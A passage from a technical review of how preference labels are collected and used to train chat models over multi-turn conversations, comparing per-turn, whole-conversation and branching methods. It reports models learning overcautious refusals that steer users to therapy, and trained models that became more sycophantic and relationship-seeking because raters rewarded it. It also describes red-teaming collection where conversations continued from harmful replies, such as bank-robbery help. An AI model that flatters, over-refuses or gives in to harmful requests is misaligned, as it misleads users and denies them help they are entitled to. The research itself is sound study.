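| Prompted with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled choices, and knowing who made each choice added only about 1.5 points. One reason may be that PRISM participants scored about 19 turns each on average, which is little data for learning one person's preferences. Knowing who made each choice could help more in a dataset with hundreds of choices per person.

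The experiment also shows what the models learned from PRISM's choices. The two models trained on them wrote opening replies that averaged 71 characters longer than those of the other two. An AI grader scored the trained models half a point higher on sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 0.63 points higher on "relationship-seeking", which means acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. Participants liked these traits. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points, although concrete content had about twice as large an association. Those ratings covered whole conversations, so judging conversations as a whole would probably not have removed the reward for flattery.

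### Asking first or guessing

The choice between the lamb menu and the question about dietary restrictions is a good test of per-turn labels. The judge labels this choice only at the first turn, and whether the label is right depends on what the judge knows then.

In a live chat, the judge is also the user, who already knows whether any guests are vegetarian and can reject the lamb if any are. Lang and colleagues object that a rater can't tell whether asking or answering is better without seeing the user's response. That objection is weaker for this judge than for an outside one, such as an OpenAssistant volunteer ranking replies to a stranger's question.

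The reward model has only the text, though, and the opening message doesn't mention the guests, so it can learn only how often each reply wins. Suppose 70% of hosts have no vegetarian guests and pick the menu, while the other 30% pick the question. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the menu about 0.85 points higher than the question, and a policy trained on that score will learn to guess rather than ask.

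Guessing may still be the worse habit. If answering the question takes every host one minute and sorting out a wrong menu takes five, guessing wastes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average, against one minute for asking. With these invented times, asking is better on average when fewer than 80% of hosts would be happy with the lamb, but the menu wins most comparisons when more than 50% would be. Between 50% and 80%, most labels therefore favour the reply that wastes more time. Comparing whole conversations would not fix this, because hosts without vegetarian guests would still prefer the conversation that got to a menu sooner. Recording how strongly people prefer a reply would help, since a host with vegetarian friends should mind the lamb much more than the others mind a question.

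Length probably pushes in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant picked it. If that held here, a menu 300 characters longer than the question would have odds of about 3.9 to 1, or a 79% chance of winning, based on length alone. This is a rough extrapolation because the replies in the experiment were mostly attempts to answer, not questions.

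Even the user cannot know whether the assistant will make good use of the answer to a clarifying question. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports tests of eight models on code, databases, actions and mathematics. Spreading a task's details over several turns instead of giving them all at once lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 points. Adding a clarification exchange that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered it by another 4.4 points. A clarifying question therefore has to gather enough information to make up for the accuracy lost to an extra exchange. That loss may shrink as models improve, since GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition.

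Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" but finds out which tone only by reading drafts that get it wrong, so asking them doesn't help. In one of the paper's tests, simulated users worked with an assistant on a drawing. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted to help users explore what they wanted, it asked mostly clarifying questions that they could not answer, and the share of their wishes that emerged fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The host who needs a menu for six friends probably knows what they eat, but might not know whether dinner should be formal until seeing two menus.

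Labels work better when somebody has already established whether a question was necessary. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, started from datasets of conversations in which an assistant either answers a request or asks for clarification. At each assistant turn, they used the dataset's own reply as the preferred one and had Google's Gemini Ultra write a rejected reply that did the opposite. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables and measured how well it chose between asking and answering. The score, macro F1, gives both actions equal weight even if one is rare:

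| Training method | 50 examples | 250 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset's replies | 69.0 | 86.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 87.7 |
| DPO that also simulates the rest of the conversation | 82.2 | 89.6 |

With 250 examples, training on ordinary preference pairs taught the choice between a menu and a question almost as well as the method that simulated what happened next, but with 50 it did worse than imitation. The labels were unusually clean because they came from people who had marked which requests were ambiguous. Labels are much noisier when crowdworkers choose between the two replies.

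### How predictable choices are at each turn

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a large set of held-out comparisons from Anthropic's chats. The models were somewhat more accurate at the first turn than at later ones, where accuracy stayed nearly constant even as the conversation history grew. If the later comparisons were mostly noise, the models would have predicted them badly.

Two things might explain the small advantage at the first turn. The opening message usually states the whole task, while a later choice may depend on something the user mentioned two messages earlier. Every conversation also has a first turn, so training includes more examples of it than of any other turn.

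The flat line afterwards is hard to interpret because a reward model that ignored the history and rewarded clear, detailed prose could also be equally accurate at every turn. A developer can test for this by giving the reward model the same pair of replies with a history from another conversation. If accuracy barely fell, the model would be judging the replies almost independently of the history. Bai and colleagues also trained on all the turns together, so their result doesn't show how a model trained only on last turns would have done.

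First turns are sometimes uninformative. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with two models at once, choose the better reply at each of six turns, and continue from it. Every conversation began with the worker writing "Hi!". The researchers expected BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters to win, but at the first turn it did very poorly against a version with 90 million, apparently because it answered with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. It did better in later turns. Anthropic's workers opened with real requests, so their first comparisons were more informative. A developer can remove opening turns that are only greetings, such as those in PRISM, before training.

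### Training on longer histories

Several experiments have measured whether preference pairs with longer histories improve a model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs per experiment, with a larger model scoring the replies. In one comparison, pairs with multi-turn histories raised the score on the second turn of MT-Bench, a test made of two-turn conversations, by 0.7 over pairs with single-turn histories, but did not improve results on single-turn tests.

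The 0.7-point gain is probably on a 100-point scale. MT-Bench scores normally run up to 10, and on that scale the combined improvements that He and colleagues found raised the model from 6.38 to 7.23. They call the multi-turn gain marginal, which would be odd if it were nearly that large. They suggest that existing benchmarks put too little weight on long conversations to show a larger one.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger effect by using a test designed for the purpose. The test put up to seven related user messages and replies in front of ordinary prompts. An AI judge then compared each model's final answer with its answer to the same prompt alone. If a model handles history perfectly, its answers with history should win at least half of the comparisons. Most of the ten models tested fell below half, including GPT-5.2 at 47.6%.

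They then trained Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, with DPO on its usual preference data plus different amounts of synthetic multi-turn data. "Self-talk" in the table means conversations in which a language model wrote the user's messages as well:

| Added preference data | Win rate against GPT-4's single-turn answers | Win rate against its own single-turn answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 35.0% |
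| 10,000 conversations with messages added in front | 39.1% | 41.2% |
| 10,000, including some self-talk | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| 20,000, including some self-talk | 43.4% | 44.2% |

The added conversations helped even when they made up less than 5% of the preference data, and single-turn performance hardly changed. The researchers placed the original prompt last so that its preference pair, a preferred reply from a stronger model and a rejected one from a weaker model, stayed valid. Nobody compared the earlier replies, which matters for the objection to per-turn labels. A model can therefore improve at long conversations from final-turn pairs alone, as long as the pairs have long histories. This supports the view that history length matters more than whether anyone labelled the earlier turns.

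Li and colleagues also trained on synthetic pairs that a per-turn design can't produce. They cut existing conversations at a random turn and had Gemini continue each one twice, for up to five turns. In the worse continuation, Gemini privately changed each user question into a related one and answered that instead. If the user asked for a shopping list, the reply might be a good account of which wines go with lasagne. A choose-and-continue chat has no second conversation to compare, and OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies to the same message, not whole threads.

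Adding the synthetic pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test, from 85.7% to 87.2%. The gain was largest in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%. Some of the overall gain may come from the training schedule. Li and colleagues trained both reward models for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the model trained on ordinary pairs alone went through its 73,000 pairs about 2.2 times, while the model that also had synthetic pairs went through its 104,000 about 1.5 times. The extra repetition may have made the first model overfit more.

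In the experiment closest to choose-and-continue, Kim and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simulated user. Each simulated user has a hidden tree of wishes, from "includes an animal" through "includes a pet" to "includes a cat", and can at first express only the most general ones. At each turn, GPT-4.1 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini both reply. Each reply earns one point for every wish it uncovers, minus up to one point for length. The higher-scoring reply is added to the history, the two replies form a preference pair, and the conversation continues for five turns. This gave about 2,500 pairs for each of three tasks.

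The table shows the percentage of hidden wishes each model uncovered in test conversations, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. "Best untrained" is the original model with or without a prompt to help users explore, whichever did better.

| Model and task | Best untrained | DPO on every turn's pair | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
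| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 47.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 45.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 46.9 | 42.6 |

Training on per-turn pairs alone beat the best untrained model in three cases out of six, and imitation followed by DPO beat it in four. Kim and colleagues also ran a study in which 75 people each wrote with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, against 80% for the original, a difference of one person in groups of about 25.

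The simulation is more useful for showing what a per-turn judge can reward. The simulator's rules credit a reply for what it helps the user discover, so a question earns a point immediately if it is useful and nothing otherwise. The simulator can score replies this way because it has the complete list of the user's wishes. A human judge doesn't have that list and usually compares how good the two replies look.

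### Whether good turns make a good conversation

Adding up per-turn scores does not give a score for the conversation, because scores for replies to different histories aren't comparable. The conversation that opens with the lamb menu could have a higher total than the one that opens with the clarifying question, even if it isn't better. People's judgments of single turns can also differ from their judgments of whole conversations, and *InterMT* includes both kinds of judgment.

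In its data, replies that scored well individually, on qualities such as text quality and coherence with the context, could still form a conversation that drifted in style and left out key steps. In the dinner conversation, the lasagne recipe and the shopping list might both be excellent, but the assistant might never mention that the lasagne needs to go in the oven before the guests arrive. The comparisons may not reveal this omission, because both replies at each turn may share it.

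InterMT nevertheless found turn-level labels better than whole-conversation labels for training models to predict human preferences. Models trained on one kind of label could also partly predict the other, and going from whole conversations to single turns was easier than the reverse. Training on the first few turns helped a model predict preferences at later ones, though less so the further ahead they were. These results may not hold for text chats with real people, because the conversations mixed text and images and AI agents wrote the user's messages.

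They also don't prove that turn-level labels capture what people want. Whole conversations are harder to judge, so their labels may be noisier, and any model will look worse at predicting noisier labels. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants scored and ranked the same four conversations in one session, and the model with the top score was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

Smith and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment most directly, though to evaluate models and not to train them. They tested BlenderBot against three weaker versions of itself. In one procedure, workers chose a reply at every turn and the conversation continued from it. In the other, different workers read two finished conversations and chose the model they would prefer to talk to. The table gives the percentage of judgments in BlenderBot's favour:

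| The weaker version | Share of turns won, all six turns | Share of conversations in which it won more of turns 2–6 | Whole conversations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could give very short replies | 63% | 74% | 77% |
| Had far fewer parameters | 48% | 49% | 56% |
| Had no training on dialogue | 80% | 93% | 70% |

Neither procedure was better overall. Choosing at every turn was much better at exposing the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies are obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation and easier to miss when reading a transcript. Whole conversations were slightly better at showing differences that build up, such as a habit of short replies. The middle column makes the per-turn method look better because Smith and colleagues chose that way of counting to separate the models as much as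 possible. But even the plain share of turns distinguished the model without dialogue training better than whole-conversation judgments did.

Whole-conversation ratings have their own bias, as they seem to depend more on later replies. In a separate task, workers rated every reply from a single model and then the whole conversation. Their ratings of later replies tended to predict the final rating better than their ratings of earlier ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that people remember the end of a chat best. If so, an early mistake that the assistant corrected may barely affect the final rating.

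Some differences between models can be judged from the first reply alone. In the PRISM-X experiment, the ranking of the four models was the same after one reply as after a full conversation. Those models differed in reply length, warmth and sycophancy, which are visible immediately. But a first reply can't show that a model will forget the vegetarians by the fourth turn.

### A direct comparison

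None of these experiments trains one model on per-turn labels and another on final-turn labels from the same conversations, with everything else equal. He and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues, varied the length of the history, while Li and colleagues varied how many turns differed between two conversations. Kim and colleagues used pairs from every turn in all their DPO training and did not test training on only the last pair. Smith and colleagues compared the two relevant kinds of judgment but did not train a model on them.

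A fair test would train three models on pairs from the same set of choose-and-continue conversations. The first would use the pair from every turn, the second only the last pair of each conversation, and the third as many pairs as the second, drawn at random from all turns. The first model could beat the second just because it had more data. If the third beat the second, that would show that labels on early and middle replies contain useful information missing from labels on final replies. People would hold new conversations with each model and judge the individual replies and the whole conversation.

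This test would still leave out the links between turns, because all three models would train on separate pairs. If the third model did no better than the second, the remaining reasons to judge every turn would be that the comparisons are cheaper to collect and that they allow training methods that use what happened later in the conversation.

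## Giving an early reply credit for what follows

A per-turn label can't credit a reply for making later turns go better, because the judge compares the sibling replies before those turns exist. Researchers have tried to address this by continuing the conversation from each sibling, scoring what follows and training the model on those scores. Almost all of this work uses simulated users.

### Immediate quality and value

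The *immediate quality* of a reply is how good it looks to a judge who reads only the history and the reply. Its *value* is that quality plus the expected quality of later turns. Write q(h, y) for the immediate quality of reply y after history h, and V(h, y) for its value. Then:

V(h, y) = q(h, y) + γ × E[V(h′, y′)]

Here h′ is the next history, made up of h, y and the user's next message, and y′ is the assistant's next reply. E is the average over the messages the user might send and the replies the model might then write. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later turns count. At the last turn nothing follows, so the value equals the immediate quality. Some methods score only the finished conversation, which is the same as setting q to zero at every turn but the last.

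In the dinner conversation, suppose the user has just said that two guests are vegetarian. The assistant can keep the lamb and add a dish of baked vegetables, or replace the lamb with lasagne. The user will then ask for a cooking timetable. Half of such users have two ovens and half have one, which makes the lamb and the vegetables hard to time. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 5, and the numbers are invented:

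| Reply | Immediate quality | Timetable, two ovens | Timetable, one oven | Average timetable | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and baked vegetables | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 6.25 |
| Lasagne | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 7.05 |

A per-turn judge rates the lamb one point higher, but the lasagne's value is 0.8 higher. Their values are equal at γ = 0.5, and below that the lamb is higher on both measures.

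In practice, a developer has to estimate the true averages from sample continuations. With a single continuation of each reply, the lamb scores 7.6 or 4.9 and the lasagne 7.5 or 6.6. The lamb wins whenever its user has two ovens, so the label is wrong half the time. With ten independent continuations of each reply, the label is wrong about 4% of the time.

An early reply's value also depends on the model that writes the later replies. If that model learns to write good timetables for one oven, the lamb becomes a better choice, and labels from an older version of the model are out of date. Scores must also be comparable across different conversation histories. An ordinary reward model can't guarantee this, so these methods use fixed scoring scales or final outcomes instead.

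### Looking ahead before choosing a reply

The simplest change to a choose-and-continue chat is to delay the choice until each candidate has been played forward a little. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, did this for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The counsellor was Llama-2-7B, a small open model. GPT-3.5 played the patients, who smoked or were obese, and also acted as the judge. At each turn, the procedure works like this:

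1. The counsellor model writes several candidate replies to the same history.
2. For each candidate, the patient and the counsellor continue the conversation for five more messages, three from the patient and two from the counsellor.
3. The judge fills in two questionnaires about each extended conversation, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the relationship between patient and counsellor.
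4. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, unless their scores are less than 0.1 apart.
5. The conversation continues from the best candidate. The patient writes a fresh message, and the simulated futures are discarded.

The researchers trained the counsellor on the pairs with DPO, generated new conversations with the improved model, and repeated the cycle seven times. For comparison, they ran the same procedure without step 2, so the judge scored each candidate as soon as the model wrote it.

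On a five-point scale, the untrained model scored 3.45, the best model without look-ahead 3.78, and the best with it 3.98. The gap between the best models was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although their gap on the relationship questionnaire was. The look-ahead version also scored higher after every one of the seven rounds, averaging 3.85 against 3.65. These are not independent tests, because each round builds on the one before, but they make a real advantage more likely.

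Each candidate here gets only one simulated future, which in the oven example gave the wrong label half the time. Baruch and colleagues reduce this error by giving every branch the same patient profile. Testing both dinner replies on the same ten hosts, instead of a different ten for each, would cut the error from 4% to about 0.1%. *CollabLLM* (2025) goes further in principle, defining the reward for a reply as the average score over the conversations that might follow it.

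Even a short look-ahead can help. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports that models learned to ask clarifying questions better from labels covering two turns than from single-turn labels. The user answers a clarifying question in the next turn, so looking one turn ahead captures much of the benefit.

### Passing results back up a tree

Preference Tree Optimization discards each continuation after using it to rank one set of sibling replies. If a developer keeps the branches, one ending can help label every reply that led to it. Savage (2025) used this idea in *Conversation Forests* to train a model to interview patients. The model asked two questions, another model answered as the patient, and GPT-4o guessed the diagnosis. A separate GPT-4o grader gave 1 point for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise.

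For each case, the model wrote four opening questions and four second questions after each of them, giving 16 endings. The method, Savage Conversation Forests, turns the grades into training signals in three steps:

1. The reward for an opening question is the average grade of the four endings below it.
2. The software compares the reward for each second question only with its siblings' rewards, since they share a history.
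3. It then rescales the results separately at each depth, so that opening questions are measured against opening questions and second questions against second questions.

Suppose the endings after one opening question earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and those after another earn 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. A grade of 0.5 is below average in the first group and above average in the second. Training therefore discourages the follow-up questions that earned 0.5 in the first group and encourages the one that earned 0.5 in the second, though all of them led to equally good diagnoses. The opening question gets the credit for reaching a promising history. Without rescaling by depth, the signal for opening questions would be weaker, because an average of four grades varies less than a single grade.

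Savage compared this with a version that held ten separate conversations per case, so that both versions wrote 20 questions. The table gives the share of possible diagnosis points each model earned on new cases:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.1% | 45.5% |
| Trained on separate conversations | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| Trained on branching conversations | 49.2% | 48.8% |

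Branching added three or four points over the untrained models. For Ministral, it beat training on separate conversations by 12.6 points, but that gap mostly reflects how badly the separate-conversations version trained. Three medical professionals rated the questions from the two trained Llama models and found those from the branching version more open-ended. A model could plausibly learn this from later turns, because an open question looks vague on its own but draws out a fuller answer.

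Savage expects larger gains in longer interviews, but with four branches per turn, a five-turn interview needs 1,364 questions per case, compared with 20 for two turns. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this growth by branching in only a few places. Their software generates several complete attempts at a task, then returns to random points inside them and finishes the task again from there. A new ending takes on average about half as much computation as a complete attempt, so two complete attempts and four extra endings take about as much as four complete attempts but provide six endings.

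Ji and colleagues studied models that answer questions by searching, not dialogue, but their analysis applies to any branching data. They show that when every ending is either a success or a failure, comparing endings within a tree pushes the model in the same direction as DPO on pairs at each step, differing only in strength. Outcome labels at the end of each branch can therefore replace preference labels at the steps before it.

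*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines outcomes with scores at each turn. A judge scores every reply from an AI health coach from 1 to 5 on three skills: drawing out the client's reasons to change, responding well to reluctance, and empathy. The software then applies the value formula backward from the ends of the tree, averaging over the client messages and coach replies it has generated.

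The trees are *balanced*, meaning that every branch has the same number of continuations. At a chosen point, the coach writes three replies, the simulated client answers each in three ways, and both do the same again, which gives 81 endings. Balance keeps the comparison between sibling replies fair. Every score is at least 1, so each extra turn adds to a reply's value, and in an uneven tree a reply could rank higher just because its conversation ran longer.

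A pair of replies enters the training data only if one has at least as high a value as the other on all three skills and a higher value on at least one. Long and colleagues describe comparing replies at the same level of a tree, which at deeper levels could include replies to different histories. The DPO loss they use assumes both replies share a history, so only sibling pairs fit it properly.

The simulated client also learns from the same trees, but with the preferences reversed, so it is rewarded for messages that lead to worse coaching. On a difficult client from the eighth round of training, the coach scored 4.25 after 12 rounds, while a coach trained against an unchanging client stopped improving and scored 3.10. That test favours the first coach, which had trained against closely related clients. On three new simulated clients, the first coach beat GPT-5.5, which was given the scoring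 rules in its prompt, by 0.07 and 0.09 points on two and lost on the third. However, coaching mistakes such as unwanted advice appeared in 0.33% of the coach's sentences on average, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5.5.

### Training on the difference between two futures

A developer who only wants to know which of two siblings has the higher value does not need a full tree. REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues introduced, picks a turn at random, has the current model write two replies to the same history, and continues each to the end of the conversation with a simulated user. A reward model scores the two complete conversations. Call the replies A and B and the final scores R_A and R_B. Training then minimises:

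Loss = [(1/η) × (log(π(A | h) / π₀(A | h)) − log(π(B | h) / π₀(B | h))) − (R_A − R_B)]²

The symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss, except that π₀ is now a copy of the model from the start of the current round. The constant η controls how far the model may move. With η = 0.5 and a score gap of 2, the loss reaches zero when training has raised the odds of A relative to B by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Unlike DPO, which uses only the order of the two replies, this loss also uses the size of the score gap.

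The gap between one pair of endings may be misleading. But a squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, so over many pairs the errors tend to cancel and the model learns the difference in value. Gao and colleagues call this a difference in Q-values, the usual reinforcement learning term for what V measures here.

They trained Llama-3-8B-it, with Llama-3.1-70B-it playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's at each turn. The table shows REFUEL and three alternatives that use the same form of loss. The four methods differ in where the conversation histories came from and in whether training covered only the last turn or any turn, with the rest of the conversation simulated.

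| Histories | Turns trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Last | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Existing dataset | Any | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current model | Last | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Current model (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training on any turn with a simulated ending added about 2.5 points regardless of which histories the model saw, and using fresh histories added about another 2.5. REFUEL did worse than the simplest alternative at the first turn and better at later turns, as expected of a method that gives up some immediate quality for better results later. However, the test used only 500 conversations, so each single-turn figure has a margin of error of about four points either way.

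Gao and colleagues also tested a version without a simulated user, taking the questions from existing conversations, including Anthropic's. REFUEL beat the best alternative by 82.8% to 80.2% on Anthropic's data and by 79.6% to 73.4% on the other dataset. But questions written in advance stay the same whatever the assistant says. In the dinner conversation, the user would ask the same question about timing whether the assistant had suggested lamb or lasagne. Continuing a conversation this way shows how a reply affects the model's own later replies, but not how it affects what the user does.

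DMPO, which stands for direct multi-turn preference optimisation, needs neither branching nor a reward model. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from pairs of complete attempts at the same task, one better than the other. Their loss replaces the single log-ratio for each reply in DPO with a weighted sum over all the turns of an attempt. In an attempt with T turns, numbered from 0, the weight of turn t is:

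φ(t, T) = γ^t × (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

With three turns and γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Earlier replies therefore get more credit when an attempt succeeds and more blame when it fails. As γ approaches zero, only the first turn counts and the loss becomes the one-turn DPO loss. The weight depends only on a reply's position, so if a good opening is followed by a terrible shopping list, DMPO penalizes the opening most.

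Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on simulated online shopping, science experiments and household chores. When many of the rejected attempts were repetitive or meaningless, DMPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. With cleaner data, they compared it with ETO, which also uses pairs of complete attempts but with an ordinary DPO loss. On familiar science tasks, DMPO scored 0.724 and ETO 0.685, but a simpler method that imitates successful attempts reached 0.716. On shopping and new science tasks, DMPO and ETO scored almost the same.

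Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) later found the same near-tie in conversation. In *SDPO*, they trained models to pursue social goals in role-played conversations, such as negotiations. DMPO averaged 5.43 and ETO 5.45 on a score that combines reaching the goal with keeping a good relationship. They also argue that DMPO's derivation counts the discount twice and adjusts for length without a rigorous proof.

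Their alternative uses branching again. GPT-4o finds the turn where a poor conversation went wrong, the model generates five new continuations from that point, and the best one is paired with the original. Training uses only the stretch of turns that made the difference, with the same number of turns on each side. This scored 5.63, compared with 5.34 for DPO on the faulty turn alone. The ranking suggests that later turns contain useful information, and that it helps to know where two conversations diverged. DMPO is still used where complete attempts are easy to score. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), for example, applies it to pairs of attempts at the same command-line task.

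### What human-collected trees can supply

OpenAssistant's conversation trees are suited to estimating value because volunteers continued both sibling replies. But under the published settings, each assistant reply gets only one user follow-up. With one follow-up per reply, the oven example gave the wrong label half the time. The error rate is probably higher here, because different volunteers wrote the follow-ups on the two branches and may have imagined different users.

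The trees also have no outcome label, and the rankings can't replace one. Every complete set of two siblings has one winner and one loser, so the replies below the first explanation of division by zero have the same average rank as those below the second, however good or bad they are. Volunteers' separate ratings of individual messages could serve as a rough q, but the estimate would then describe how well volunteers continued from each explanation, and a model in training might continue quite differently.

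Human trees can still supply realistic starting points. A developer could take a set of sibling replies from OpenAssistant, have the current model and a simulated user continue each reply many times, and score the endings. The second row of the REFUEL table reports results for a similar method, which used existing histories with simulated endings and did better than training on the last turn alone.

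Choose-and-continue data have a more basic gap, because nobody continues the conversation from the losing reply. PRISM's scores from 1 to 100 can show that a conversation went well after the preferred reply, but there is no conversation from a losing reply to compare it with. Where many people start from the same prepared replies, as in Meta's Community Alignment data, different people continue from different replies, but they choose those replies themselves. If the people who picked the lasagne are mostly vegetarians, and their conversations go well, the reason may be the people and not the reply. A collector could avoid this by occasionally continuing from a reply chosen at random, though some participants would then have to carry on from an answer they liked less.

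### The price of simulation

Simulation can produce as many continuations of a conversation as a developer can pay for, but their worth depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. To test this, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else fixed, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. One simulated user was a model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

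Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's rewards, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained assistant, choosing it 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). They chose the assistant trained against the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the role-player's poor result to its predictable, cooperative and well-organised messages. In the value formula, E is then an average over too few kinds of user. If every simulated host mentions the single oven right away, the assistant never learns which replies work for a host who forgets to.

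A larger role-playing model didn't clearly help. On an automated benchmark, moving from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant only from 61.3% to 63.3%, within the margin of error. The same increase in size for the simulator trained on human messages raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. The best simulated user learned from human conversations, so simulating futures doesn't remove the need for them.

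The other dependence is on an automated judge, and the benchmark in this study shows that such judges can overstate gains. AI judges gave the assistant trained against the simplest role-player a 55.4% win rate over the untrained one, and the assistant trained against the realistic user 68.4%. Human judges gave them 50.6% and 58.1%. The tasks differed, but the results from Preference Tree Optimization, Savage Conversation Forests and REFUEL come from AI judges alone, and in the first two the same judge also produced the training labels. Their reported gains may shrink with real users.

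Long and colleagues checked their judge against a human expert, who agreed with it on 62 of 80 pairs. Agreement fell from 90% early in training to 65% in round nine, as both replies in each pair became competent. The researchers picked the pairs with the largest gaps in value, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower. The expert also saw only the history and the two replies, not the simulated turns that followed. When the expert disagreed, the judge may have been wrong, or the preferred reply may have looked worse at first but led to a better conversation. The expert would have to read the continuations too to tell which.

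## How the choice of continuation shapes later histories

When a conversation continues from a reply, that reply becomes part of the history at every later turn. The rule for choosing which reply to continue from therefore determines which situations the data cover.

### Conversations that improve and conversations that get worse

In Anthropic's 2022 data collection, helpfulness workers continued from the better reply, while red-teaming workers continued from the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues observe that helpfulness conversations therefore became more desirable as they proceeded, while red-teaming conversations became less so. They had red-teaming workers continue from the more harmful reply so that the workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour.

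Suppose a red-teaming worker asks for help planning a bank robbery. One reply refuses, and the other suggests a quiet time of day. The reward model learns from this pair to score the refusal higher. But the conversation continues from the suggestion, so by the second turn the assistant is already helping. Workers respond to a refusal with an argument or a new excuse only when both replies refuse, so the data contain few examples of an assistant that stays firm and civil for several turns.

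The workers' conversations also supplied starting points for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues took about 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and added 369,000 that a language model had written. A prompt from the middle of a red-teaming conversation would include the harmful replies that came before it.

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The model's scores on red-teaming prompts had climbed to the upper tail of the red-teaming data, where the reward model had few training examples, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the range of the data.

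Refusing is easy to learn, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could also explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator". To learn this from comparisons, a model needs to see good replies compared with better ones in the later turns of a hostile conversation. Bai and colleagues blame the shortage of such comparisons on the downward rule, under which the model could learn what to avoid after the first turn but not what to do instead.

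That explanation is reasonable, but Bai and colleagues did not test it by collecting red-teaming data under both rules. Part of the problem did not come from the histories. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. The red-teaming replies also came from weaker models. About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons used the project's first model, whereas 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons used improved ones, so excellent replies to harmful requests would have been scarce under either rule. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, without changing the red-teaming histories.

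They advise anyone training a harmless assistant to have users mostly choose replies that move the conversation in a beneficial direction. But when they asked workers to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful reply, some workers found the task confusing and made errors. An interface could ask separately which reply is better and which one to continue from, but workers would then have to make a second decision every turn. Continuing from the less harmful reply would also uncover fewer of the failures that appear only after a model has started to give in to harmful requests.

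### Little practice at recovering from mistakes

Following this advice everywhere would create the opposite gap. If a user notices that one reply is wrong and picks another, the wrong reply disappears from the conversation. The training data then contains few histories in which the model has made an obvious mistake, and few comparisons between better and worse ways of correcting one.

Continuing from the preferred reply keeps fewer mistakes out of later histories than it first seems, because a preferred reply only has to beat its sibling. Both replies may be wrong, or the problem may emerge later, as it did with the lamb menu. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Mistakes that people miss therefore stay in the histories, while mistakes a user would have noticed and complained about straight away are scarce. Red-teaming histories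 contain plenty of bad replies, but these concern harmful requests, not errors such as getting a sum wrong or forgetting that a guest is vegetarian.

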